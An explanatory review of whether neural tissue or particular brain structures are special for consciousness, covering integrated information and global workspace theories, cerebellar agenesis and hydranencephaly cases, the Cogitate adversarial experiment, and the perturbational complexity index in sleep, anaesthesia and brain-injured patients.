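# Whether neural tissue is special for consciousness, and whether some brains are optimised for it

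## What would it mean for neural tissue to be special, or for a brain to be optimised for consciousness?

A system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Someone tasting coffee or dreaming is conscious in this sense, while a person under deep general anaesthesia usually isn't. Brains are the only systems that nearly everyone accepts as conscious, but there is no agreement about why. The reason may be the living material, something that nerve cells do, or how the cells connect. Some arrangements of neurons may also suit consciousness better than others, and evolution or learning may have pushed brains towards them.

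### Neurons, brain regions and networks

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in the nervous system. They signal mainly with spikes, which *The Neuroscience of Consciousness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes as large changes in electrical potential across the cell's membrane. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where one neuron acts on another. At most synapses in a human brain, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. A neuron in the visual system spikes when a suitable stimulus appears in its receptive field, a particular region of space, so its spikes carry information about what is there.

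The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of tissue, a few millimetres thick, on the outside of the brain's two hemispheres. The thalamus lies deep in the middle of the brain. Most sensory signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, and the cortex sends many fibres back, so researchers often treat the two as one unit, the thalamocortical system. The cerebellum, underneath the hemispheres at the back, helps control movement and contains most of the brain's neurons, yet it seems to contribute little to conscious experience.

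A network's architecture is the pattern of connections among its parts. In a feed-forward network, signals travel in only one direction, so a neuron's activity cannot later affect that same neuron. In a recurrent network, some connections loop back, so the network's current activity depends partly on its activity a moment earlier. The thalamocortical system has many such loops.

### Tononi and Edelman's question

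In 1998 the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman raised a difficulty for the search for the neurons behind consciousness. Suppose the neurons whose activity goes with experience all turned out to sit in one layer of the cortex, or to contain the same unusual molecule. That would tell a surgeon which cells to avoid, but it would not explain why having that location or molecule should make experience go with those neurons rather than with their neighbours, which work in much the same way.

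Tononi and Edelman's own answer concerned the behaviour of a whole group of neurons rather than single neurons. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, trace this answer to two features of every experience. An experience is integrated, in that the subject has it as a whole, and differentiated, in that it is one of a vast repertoire of possible experiences. Tononi and Edelman proposed that the underlying neural activity should have both features too, and that a single mathematical measure, dynamical complexity, could capture the combination. This measure is high only between two extremes. If every neuron fires independently, the group has a huge number of possible states but no unity, and if all of them fire in lockstep, it has unity but almost no variety.

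The 1998 question applies to this answer too, since it isn't obvious why integration and differentiation should bring experience with them either. The proposal does have an advantage over a location or a molecule, because it resembles what it is meant to explain. But it didn't say what suffices for consciousness. Barrett and colleagues note that Tononi took that step in 2004 with integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a system's irreducible cause-and-effect power over itself and calls its quantity Φ (phi).

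### Material, activity or wiring

People who say that neural tissue is special may mean different things. The *material claim* is that living tissue matters in itself, so that two systems could do all the same things and only the living one would be conscious. The *activity claim* is that consciousness depends on something that neurons do and the parts of other systems don't. The *wiring claim* is that consciousness depends on a system's architecture, and that brains happen to have the right one.

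Imagining a silicon copy of a brain brings out the differences, but the kind of copy matters. In a part-for-part copy, an electronic device replaces each neuron, and physical links connect the devices as synapses connected the neurons. In a software copy, an ordinary computer calculates what every neuron would have done, and the computer's physical connections look nothing like a brain's.

If the material claim is right, neither copy is conscious, however well it works. The activity claim leaves both cases open until someone specifies which activity matters. One candidate is the brain's electromagnetic field, where the theorist Johnjoe McFadden locates consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that if he is right, an ordinary digital computer is the wrong kind of system, because engineers design it to suppress stray fields. Hardware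 that generated richly structured fields might still qualify.

On the wiring claim, the part-for-part copy is conscious, but the claim's supporters disagree about the software copy. According to IIT, what matters is the physical causes and effects inside the machine, and a conventional computer does not acquire a brain's causal structure by simulating one. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the material, much as anything that pumps blood in the right way could count as a heart. A computational functionalist who thinks the brain's wiring matters thinks so because of the computations it makes possible, and would accept that the software copy is conscious if it carried out the same ones. Chandaria and colleagues list the assumptions behind this position: that a computer could in principle simulate the relevant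 brain dynamics, that real hardware could run the simulation, and that the simulation would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on. Someone could dispute any of these without believing that cells are magical.

Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties. In the neuroscientist Anil Seth's version, only living systems can be conscious. The philosopher John Searle compared consciousness to digestion, since a computer model of the stomach doesn't digest anything. In the weaker form of the view, biology is needed only to achieve the right functional organisation, which in practice makes this form a version of the activity claim. A strong biological naturalist would deny that a non-biological copy was conscious even if it had that organisation.

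The line between material and activity is blurred. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes a role from the mechanism that plays it, and suggests that consciousness may depend on both. He calls this the "meat hypothesis". Despite the name, Chandaria and colleagues explain that the hypothesis doesn't require the particular ions in our neurons, and that other ions could serve. It may instead require the electrochemical process in which neurons release chemicals into the fluid between cells and those chemicals open channels in other cells. A non-living device that worked this way might pass Block's test but would fail Seth's.

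The best-known argument that material doesn't matter for consciousness comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final silicon brain had no experience, then experience must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually while the person went on sincerely reporting vivid colours. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that experience would survive. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) regards this as the strongest argument that consciousness is independent of its substrate (the physical system that has or produces an experience), but doubts that it works. Even if it works, it covers only chips that reproduce the neurons' responses, and it can't show that such chips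 can be built.

### Three senses of "optimised"

The most ambitious reading of "this brain is optimised for consciousness" is that natural selection favoured its design *because* the design increased consciousness. Selection works through survival and reproduction, so it could have favoured experience only if experience affected what animals did. Finding that conscious animals did well isn't enough to show this, since their success might have come from some information processing that usually accompanies experience. *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* (2026) similarly requires theories to explain why certain functions depend on consciousness, as well as which functions go with it.

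A more modest reading is that selection favoured something else and integration was a by-product. Blood, for example, is red because haemoglobin, which was selected for carrying oxygen, happens to be red. Brains may likewise have become highly integrated through selection for traits such as flexible behaviour or economical wiring. Learning could have the same effect within one lifetime if networks tend to become more integrated as they get better at a task.

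The remaining sense has nothing to do with history. It says that a brain comes close to the highest value that is possible under limits of size, energy and wiring. Write Q for the quantity of interest, B for the brain, and G for any network that fits into the same volume on the same budget of energy and connections. The brain is near-optimal if the ratio

Q(B) / max Q(G)

is close to 1. The limits are an essential part of the definition. In IIT, for instance, a grid of simple logic gates can have as high a Φ as one likes if it is large enough, so without a cap on size there is no maximum for a brain to be near. One also has to name the state of the brain, since the same wiring can score very differently in wakefulness and in deep sleep.

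A brain could easily be optimised in one of these senses but not another. Evolution modifies what already exists, so it could have selected for consciousness for hundreds of millions of years and still have left brains far below the maximum. A brain could also end up near the maximum by accident. For all three senses, researchers usually calculate or measure some form of integration, and a result about integration is a result about consciousness only if a theory connects the two.

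### One level or several dimensions?

Consciousness can be raised or maximised only if there can be more or less of it. Doctors also assume this when they place patients on a scale from deep coma, through conditions such as the minimally conscious state, to alert wakefulness. A patient's position on this scale is their *level of consciousness*, meaning how conscious they are overall, as distinct from what they are conscious of.

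In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued against describing consciousness in terms of levels. They proposed instead that global states of consciousness, meaning the overall conscious condition of an organism, differ along several dimensions. Some dimensions concern which contents can enter experience. A sedated person, for example, may have only fragments of perception. Others concern what the person can do with those contents, such as report them or use them to guide deliberate action. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* (2024) reviews the debate their paper started.

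Their first argument is that if one state is ahead on some dimensions and behind on others, neither seems to be the more conscious of the two. Bayne and Olivia Carter later gave the example of the psychedelic state, in which perception and imagination seem to become richer while attention and the will suffer. The second argument is that a subject either has a point of view or doesn't, and it makes no sense to have more of one.

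The ordering argument doesn't rule out every comparison. Ordinary wakefulness plausibly scores higher than heavy sedation on every proposed dimension, and if so, it can be called more conscious. But with several dimensions, a complete ranking requires a rule for combining them into one score. Without such a rule, the share of pairs of states that can be ranked depends on the number of dimensions. If the dimensions varied independently, one of two randomly chosen states would score higher on all k of them with probability 2^(1−k), which is one half for two dimensions, 1 in 512 for ten, and close to zero for a very large number.

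The two sides are further apart on determinacy. Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard accept that global states have several dimensions, but add that awareness of a particular content also comes in degrees, because it can be more or less intense, specific and stable over time. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen replied that blurred perception changes what the subject experiences without making the subject less conscious. Some of this disagreement may come from an ambiguity. Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, distinguishes what makes an entity feel some way at all from what it feels like to be that entity. The determinacy argument is strongest when applied to the first and much weaker when applied to the second, which plainly varies from moment to moment.

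Defenders of degrees have also answered the charge that "more conscious than" is meaningless. Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that "conscious" sometimes works as a "minimal-standard" adjective, like "bent". A rod with any bend in it is bent, but another rod can still be more bent. Grammar can't settle whether consciousness itself has degrees. Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is true, although most theories imply that it does have degrees.

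Two related questions are easy to confuse with this one. The first is whether consciousness has a sharp boundary, which is separate from how much of it there can be above that boundary. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that in some cases experience is neither definitely present nor definitely absent. The second is whether states that look intermediate really are. *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* raises the possibility that consciousness switches fully on and off so often that it only appears continuous.

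The multidimensional view has gained support in research on brain-injured patients, and *Just aware enough* (2026) cites similar accounts for animals and proposals for AI. Its main weakness is that nobody has a principled way to decide what counts as a dimension. Some studies have found lower signal complexity, a common measure of brain activity, in people with ADHD, but *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* points out that nobody can yet tell whether this reflects some reduction in their experience or a flaw in the measure.

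"Brain A is more conscious than brain B" means something different on each view. If consciousness has a single level, it means that A's level is higher. If consciousness has several dimensions, it means that A scores higher on all of them or under a stated weighting, or it is shorthand for scoring higher on one. If Bayne, Hohwy and Owen are right about determinacy, the claim is mistaken, and at most A has richer contents or can do more with them.

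Even IIT, which defines a quantity of consciousness, Φ, doesn't settle which dimension of consciousness an optimised brain would maximise. Barrett and colleagues suggest describing a global state by its average Φ over time, by how much its contents change, and by how complex their structure is. They apply this to a large grid of inactive logic gates, a notorious case because IIT gives it an enormous Φ. But the grid's contents never change, and their structure is minimal, amounting to an empty space. It would be odd to call the grid more conscious than a person, or to treat it as an optimum. On this view, a design that does best on one dimension may do badly on another, so anyone who claims that evolution, learning or anything else has optimised a brain for consciousness has to say which dimension they mean.

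## Which parts of the nervous system does consciousness depend on?

Every part of the nervous system consists of living cells that signal to one another, yet damage to some parts ends consciousness while damage to others barely seems to affect it. So consciousness needs something more specific than living neurons. Most of the evidence comes from people who were born without a part of the nervous system or lost it later, and some from recordings of intact brains.

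### The cortex and the cerebellum

The most discussed comparison is between the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, say the cerebellum has 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons, or about 80%. The cortex has about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*.

These numbers are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the total to a study of four men's brains, and calculates that such a small sample only supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group, Lent's, used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, though Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure. Whichever total is right, the cerebellum still has far more neurons than the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists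 three cortical counts, the highest of which averages 21 billion, while Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, give the cerebellum more than 50 billion. If consciousness depended only on the number of neurons, it would depend mainly on the cerebellum.

The two structures also have different local circuits. Fiez and Stoodley explain that the cerebellum's outer sheet has three layers, while the cerebral cortex has six. The sheet's output comes from Purkinje cells, a type of neuron found nowhere else, which inhibit their targets (make them less likely to spike), whereas the cortex's main output is excitatory. The cerebellum contains several complete maps of the body with no clear hierarchy among them, and neighbouring patches can represent body parts that are far apart. The cerebellum and cortex do exchange signals, though, and different regions of the cerebellum work with different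 cortical networks, including those for language.

Patients who lose part or nearly all of the cerebellum to a stroke or other injury walk unsteadily and slur their speech. According to Tononi and Koch, they don't complain that their consciousness has gone or dimmed.

A few people are born without a cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who saw doctors about back pain and a 70-year-old retired mechanic who came to an emergency department with headaches. Scans showed no cerebellar tissue in either patient. Both had slurred speech and lifelong poor balance, but neither had had a brain scan before. Both plainly had experiences, since they sought care for pain.

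Popular accounts sometimes present people born without a cerebellum as unimpaired, which Fiez and Stoodley call a "neuromyth". They found evidence of both motor and cognitive impairments in all the well-studied cases. One old case is still disputed, that of H.C., who died in 1939 aged 76 and was found to have no cerebellum when anatomists happened to dissect his brain. Glickstein argued in 1994 that the stories about H.C.'s motor skills were bogus. Boyd's *Cerebellar agenesis revisited* challenges that conclusion using new clinical and employment information.

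The severity of the impairment varies a lot. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a man of 61 with severe cognitive impairment and a woman of 26 with mild impairment. The 48-year-old man in *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) had severe delays when young, but they lessened over the years. It is often hard to tell how much of the impairment comes from the missing cerebellum. In *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, Costanzo, Zanni and colleagues (2022) followed one girl for ten years as her language, memory and social functioning got worse. But her cerebral cortex was also malformed, and part of her cerebellum was present.

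Cases of cerebellar agenesis and of adult injury to the cerebellum are together strong evidence that a person can be conscious without a cerebellum. When a brain grows without one, other regions may take over its work, but this can't explain why adults remain conscious immediately after an injury. Adult injuries rarely destroy the whole cerebellum, but in agenesis it is sometimes completely absent.

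The cerebellum may still affect what a person experiences. Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, regard its role in cognition as firmly established, although nobody yet knows exactly what it does. Fiez and Stoodley suggest that it makes thought and language faster and more accurate, much as it does for movement. Someone who follows a conversation in a noisy bar more easily presumably experiences the conversation differently.

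### The spinal cord, the retina and damage to the cortex

A complete break of the spinal cord in the neck removes feeling and voluntary movement below the injury, but the person remains conscious. People who lose their retinas as adults can often still picture things and dream in images. The spinal cord and retina therefore seem to affect experience through the signals they pass on. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) accommodates such cases with the idea of a complex, a set of parts that is more integrated than competing sets and so counts as one conscious entity. In this theory, neurons outside a complex can exchange signals with it without contributing directly to its experience.

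Injuries to particular areas towards the back of the cortex can remove one kind of conscious content, such as colour or the ability to recognise faces, and leave the rest. Surgeons have removed large areas of cortex to treat severe epilepsy. Jerath, Crawford and Barnes (2015), in *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes*, summarise reports by the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurophysiologist Herbert Jasper that such patients lost information and abilities but not consciousness. No single area of cortex has turned out to be indispensable for consciousness. But widespread damage to the cortex or thalamus can leave a patient awake with no sign of awareness, and Jerath and colleagues note that some strokes confined to the thalamus cause stupor or coma.

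### Life without a cortex

The strongest evidence against a cortical view comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, usually survives. Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children with little or no cortex whose doctors had expected them to remain permanently unresponsive. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* (Coppola, Allanson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the report as finding that the children showed emotion, distinguished between things they perceived, interacted with other people, played, and seemed to enjoy some things aesthetically.

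The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker proposed that the upper brainstem can support consciousness and that the cortex elaborates its contents. He has since discussed a similar role for parts of the thalamus. Animal experiments support the view that consciousness doesn't require a cortex. Rats without one show no impairment that a casual observer would notice, and mammals still seek goals after losing their cortex. Jerath and colleagues, who defend a theory centred on the thalamus, also conclude that the cortex isn't essential for consciousness.

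That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. "Without a cortex" often means without most of it, and the remaining tissue may still function. Tononi and Koch ask whether an isolated island of working cortex could support a limited awareness, perhaps only of sound or pain, and how large it would have to be. They also warn against relying on behaviour as evidence of consciousness, since people can adjust their grip on an object or type on a keyboard without seeming to be conscious of how they do it. The children can't describe their experiences, so nobody can check whether they are conscious.

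However, play and emotional responses to familiar people are much richer than a reflex, and most of us accept similar behaviour as a sign of experience in babies, who can't describe it either. The possibility that these children feel something seems worth taking seriously, particularly when deciding how to care for them. Even if they do, that wouldn't show that the brainstem produces experience in an ordinary adult, because a brain that developed without a cortex may use its brainstem and thalamus in unusual ways.

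Everyone agrees that the brainstem matters for consciousness, because damage to certain groups of its cells causes coma. The dispute is over whether the brainstem is a source of experience or only enables the cortex to support it. Tononi and Koch classify these cells as "enabling factors", along with a heart that supplies the brain with oxygen, because they keep the cortex in a condition in which it can support experience. Merker thinks the upper brainstem itself supports experience. Both views predict coma after a brainstem injury, so more cases of such injury won't settle the dispute. A brainstem working without a cortex, or a cortex working without a brainstem, would be more informative. Hydranencephaly comes close to the first and surgically isolated cortex to the second, but nobody can report an experience in either case.

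### Does cerebellar activity follow the state of consciousness?

Coppola and colleagues also offer evidence that seems to favour the cerebellum. They analysed brain scans of 18 healthy people, both awake and sedated, and 23 patients with disorders of consciousness. Eleven of the patients were minimally conscious, and 12 were awake but showed no sign of awareness. For each 48-second window, they identified which regions were active together, then measured how complex the relations were between that window's pattern and the patterns at more distant times. They expected greater complexity in people who were more conscious.

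The cortex fitted this expectation best. Its complexity predicted a person's place in the presumed order of awareness with an odds ratio of 6.6, where 1 would mean no relation. The odds ratio was 4.0 for the regions beneath the cortex and 2.1 for the cerebellum, though the cerebellar result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). In a model that included all three, only the cortical measure remained a consistent predictor. Another analysis compared changing activity with the brain's underlying nerve fibres. In that analysis, the cerebellum on its own showed a clear relation to awareness (p = 0.001), but the relation weakened when the other regions were included (p = 0.07).

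We would expect this pattern if the cerebellum's activity changed because the cortex's did. Coppola and colleagues accept that the cerebellum may be neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, though they think it probably helps to shape the stream of experience.

Showing that the cerebellum influences the conscious state requires experiments, not just correlations. *Cerebellar Purkinje cell firing promotes conscious recovery from anesthesia state* describes an animal experiment that used light to activate Purkinje cells during deep anaesthesia. This excited neurons in the motor cortex and sped up recovery, while inhibiting the Purkinje cells slowed it down. So the cerebellum can help to wake the rest of the brain, but this doesn't show that it is part of the system that produces conscious experience.

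### The back and the front of the cortex

Even researchers who agree that consciousness depends on the cortex disagree about which part. Supporters of IIT usually favour a "hot zone" towards the back, where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) place more emphasis on the prefrontal cortex, at the front. In GNWT, information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it (called "ignition") and broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once.

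The argument that consciousness depends on the back of the cortex rests partly on patients who remain conscious after frontal damage. Tononi and Koch add that frontal activity in experiments may reflect what people do to report an experience, since a volunteer who presses a button after seeing a picture also has to remember the instructions and make a decision. GNWT's supporters can answer that the workspace extends into parietal and higher sensory areas, so losing part of the front needn't destroy it. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it makes the theory harder to test by studying patients with brain damage.

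In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a direct test of the two theories. Supporters of both sides agreed on predictions and pass marks in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recruited 256 participants and divided them among three recording methods:

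- functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen and shows where activity occurs (120 people)
- magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and shows when it occurs (102 people)
- electrodes inside the skulls of patients with epilepsy, which show both, but only where surgeons have placed them (34 people)

Participants saw pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each facing forwards, left or right and shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for a few specific targets, which made some categories relevant to the task and others irrelevant. By comparing the two, the researchers could look for brain activity that accompanied seeing a picture whether or not it was relevant to the task.

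| What the researchers tested | IIT's prediction and the result | GNWT's prediction and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain carries information about what someone sees | The back carries it, and adding frontal data doesn't help. The results agreed. | The prefrontal cortex carries it too. It did for category (face or object), but there was little or no sign of orientation and none of individual identity. |
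| How the brain maintains an experience | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. It did for category, but not for orientation. | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears. Only the first response occurred as predicted. |
| Which areas synchronise | Early visual areas stay in step with areas specialised for faces or objects. Any synchrony was brief. | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with those specialised areas. The planned measure didn't support this, but an exploratory one did. |

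The missing second ignition is a serious problem for GNWT. When a picture disappears, the person's experience changes, so the workspace ought to update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the predicted pattern, although many responded when the same pictures appeared, so the recordings weren't simply too weak. IIT failed most directly on sustained synchrony, which should have appeared if connections within the back of the cortex help to specify what someone experiences. The evidence for this failure is thinner, because the exploratory analysis had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, against 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT did better on duration, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the picture was shown.

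*Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and notes that GNWT's supporters have published their own interpretation of the data. The consortium declined to name a winner. The tests did not examine either theory's mathematical or computational core, so a supporter could give up the proposed location and keep the theory. Several other theories also predict the success of the back in the first test, which makes that result weaker evidence than it seems. Finding information in a region shows that a scientist can extract it, but not that the region uses it to produce an experience.

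Because the participants were awake and saw the pictures clearly throughout, the experiment is evidence about how the brain handles the contents of experience. It can't show which areas a person could lose and still be conscious. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

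### How far lesion evidence goes

If someone loses a part of the brain and afterwards describes their experience just as before, that part wasn't needed for the experience they describe. It might still have contributed, as each of a plane's two engines contributes to a flight even if the plane can fly on one. A small loss of experience might also go unnoticed, especially by people born without the part, who have nothing to compare their experience with.

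A deeper difficulty is that the lost part may have had an experience of its own. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the fibres between the hemispheres, and Tononi holds that the result is two separate conscious subjects. The left hemisphere controls speech in most people, so if Tononi is right, someone who only listened to what the patient said would learn about one subject and miss the other. The cerebellum can't produce speech on its own, so a patient's testimony after losing it can't show whether it had experiences.

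IIT makes this possibility explicit. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) hold that a complex excludes any other set of parts that overlaps with it. This rule doesn't exclude separate complexes elsewhere in the same brain. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* quotes a suggestion by Tononi and colleagues that groups of neurons in the cerebellum might form many tiny complexes, or "ontological dust". It objects that the cerebellum has too many connections with the cortex to be independent of it, and concludes that IIT can't explain why the cerebellum is nonconscious. But two sets of neurons can be connected without overlapping, so the objection needs a further argument. If the suggestion is right, IIT implies only that the cerebellum isn't part of the person's consciousness and has no rich experience of its own, not that it is nonconscious.

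None of this is evidence *for* experience in the cerebellum. The same doubt applies to anything that can't report whether it is conscious. Resolving it requires a theory of what makes a system conscious, and studying more people who have lost parts of their brains won't be enough.

### Rival explanations of the cerebellum's small role

IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum consists of many nearly separate modules, so it doesn't form one large complex. Other theories explain the same facts without Φ.

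Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed for vision, holds that an experience occurs when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Signals in the cerebellum mostly run one way, from the incoming fibres through the granule cells to the Purkinje cells and then out, which would explain why consciousness doesn't seem to depend on it. But some of the cerebellum's inhibitory cells feed back onto the granule cells, and longer loops run from the cerebellum to the cortex and back. Defenders of the theory therefore have to say that only some loops count, perhaps those in which neurons excite each other strongly enough to keep a signal going. That restriction is plausible, but it needs support from evidence outside the cerebellum.

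Under GNWT, the cerebellum is instead one of the brain's many unconscious specialists. It corrects the timing of a step or a syllable and sends the result to the cortex, but doesn't broadcast it across the brain. This explains why people notice that they have stumbled but not the many small corrections that usually prevent it. The cerebellum exchanges signals with many cortical networks, so wide connections can't be all that GNWT requires for consciousness. The theory also requires ignition, in which distant groups of neurons amplify each other's activity, and the cerebellum's inhibitory output cells seem poorly suited to that. GNWT gives a firmer answer than IIT about cerebellar "dust", since it allows no experience, however small, without broadcasting.

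According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state. Proponents can say that the cerebellum processes signals without representing them in this way. *Unifying biophysical consciousness theories with MaxCon* identifies consciousness with configurations of connections throughout the nervous system and rejects the search for a special region. Some of these configurations help a person perform a task without producing awareness. This account avoids drawing a boundary around the conscious part of the brain, but it doesn't explain why losing the cerebellum affects coordination so much more than awareness.

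Comparing the cortex with the cerebellum can't show which of these explanations is right, because the cortex has strong loops, wide broadcasting and close integration, while the cerebellum seems to lack all three in the required form. To distinguish the theories, researchers need cases where one feature is present without the others, such as a piece of visual cortex with working local loops but no connection to the rest of the brain. Under recurrent processing theory, it might have a simple visual experience, while GNWT implies that it has none. Patients with isolated islands of working cortex come closest to this case, but they can't report what, if anything, the island experiences.

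## Is living neural tissue enough for consciousness?

During dreamless sleep, a person keeps the same neurons and almost exactly the same connections, and the neurons keep firing. If consciousness nevertheless disappears for part of the night, then living, active cortex isn't enough for it, and the pattern of activity must matter too.

### Sleep, anaesthesia and seizures

People dream most vividly in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. In N3, the deepest of the three stages of non-REM sleep, electrodes on the scalp pick up large slow waves, about one per second. During each wave, neurons across a patch of cortex fire together and then fall silent together. The silences interrupt any exchange between areas before it can become complex.

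Sleepers don't always lose consciousness, even in N3. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about surgically isolated cortex, but it also reviews experiments in which researchers woke people from non-REM sleep and asked what they had just experienced. In three of these experiments, the sleepers reported no experience after 50%, 22% and 28% of awakenings. In a later survey, they reported none after about 70% of awakenings from N3.

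Because the answers vary, researchers can compare awakenings from the same kind of sleep, which is fairer than comparing sleep with wakefulness. Slow activity tended to be stronger, and fast activity weaker, when the sleeper reported no dream. So slow waves seem to be related to experience, not only to sleep.

General anaesthetics such as propofol also produce slow waves. A patient's failure to report anything is harder to interpret here, because several anaesthetics interfere with memory. Midazolam does this so reliably that doctors use it partly for that purpose, so someone might have an experience under it and forget it. The same worry applies to sleep, since dreams fade quickly, but less strongly when the sleeper answers within seconds of waking.

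A generalised seizure involves abnormal activity in both hemispheres at once. During an absence seizure, for example, a child may stop talking, stare for several seconds and then carry on, unaware of the gap. The cortex is very active, but vast numbers of neurons fire in the same rhythm. Casali and colleagues (2013) note in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* that widespread or excessively synchronised activity can accompany a loss of consciousness in seizures, non-REM sleep and anaesthesia. This fits Tononi and Edelman's point about neurons that fire in synchrony.

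### From a magnetic pulse to a score

Casali and colleagues wanted a single number that would be high only when brain activity was both integrated and varied. Their perturbational complexity index (PCI) scores the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Researchers hold a coil against the head and send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull, which induces an electric field in a small area of cortex. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS).
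2. About 60 electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next 300 milliseconds, a technique known as electroencephalography (EEG). A single response is noisy, so the researchers average the responses to a hundred or more pulses.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the activity arose. It then fills in a grid with a row for each location and a column for each moment, writing 1 wherever the pulse caused a statistically significant response and 0 everywhere else.
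4. An algorithm compresses the grid, much as a computer compresses a file, by counting the distinct patterns in it.

The more patterns the algorithm finds, the less compressible the response is. To make grids comparable, PCI adjusts the count for the size of the grid and the proportion of 1s:

PCI = c log₂(L) / (L × H)

Here c is the number of patterns and L is the number of entries in the grid. H is the entropy of the entries, −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the proportion of 1s. A large random grid scores about 1, and a highly regular one close to 0.

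The response to a pulse can score low because it stays local or because it is the same everywhere. Recordings from one volunteer show both cases. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse produced activity that spread to many areas, which responded in different ways, and the response scored 0.51. During non-REM sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief local response. A stronger pulse set off a slow wave across much of the cortex, but the areas all responded in much the same way. The two sleep responses had similar scores, 0.21 and 0.23, whereas a measure of spread alone would have rated the second response higher.

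Casali and colleagues applied PCI to 208 recordings from 52 people, 20 of whom had severe brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Patients with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed, and the two in this study communicated by moving their eyes up and down.

| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
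| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, unresponsive | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol, unresponsive | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon, unresponsive | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol, partly sedated | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recently emerged from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

In healthy people, the highest score during unconsciousness (0.31) was well below the lowest during full wakefulness (0.44). Scores did not differ significantly between the five cortical areas that were stimulated. The three anaesthetics work through different mechanisms but lowered PCI to similar levels, so the low scores probably reflect unconsciousness more than a side effect of one drug. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. That is only one person, but it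 suggests that PCI tracks experience and not just responsiveness. Among patients, but not healthy people, the gap was very small, with the lowest score from a minimally conscious patient only 0.01 above the highest from a vegetative patient.

### PCI in unresponsive patients

A larger study, *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016), began with 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, which can leave people unresponsive while they have vivid experiences. One cut-off on the index separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. *The hunt for hidden signs of consciousness in unreachable patients* (Juskalian, 2021) gives the cut-off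 as 0.31.

The perfect score slightly overstates the measure's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit the same 150 people. In a harder test, they applied it to 38 minimally conscious patients and classified 36 (94.7%) as conscious. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, used the published cut-off at a hospital in Moscow and found a sensitivity of 92%.

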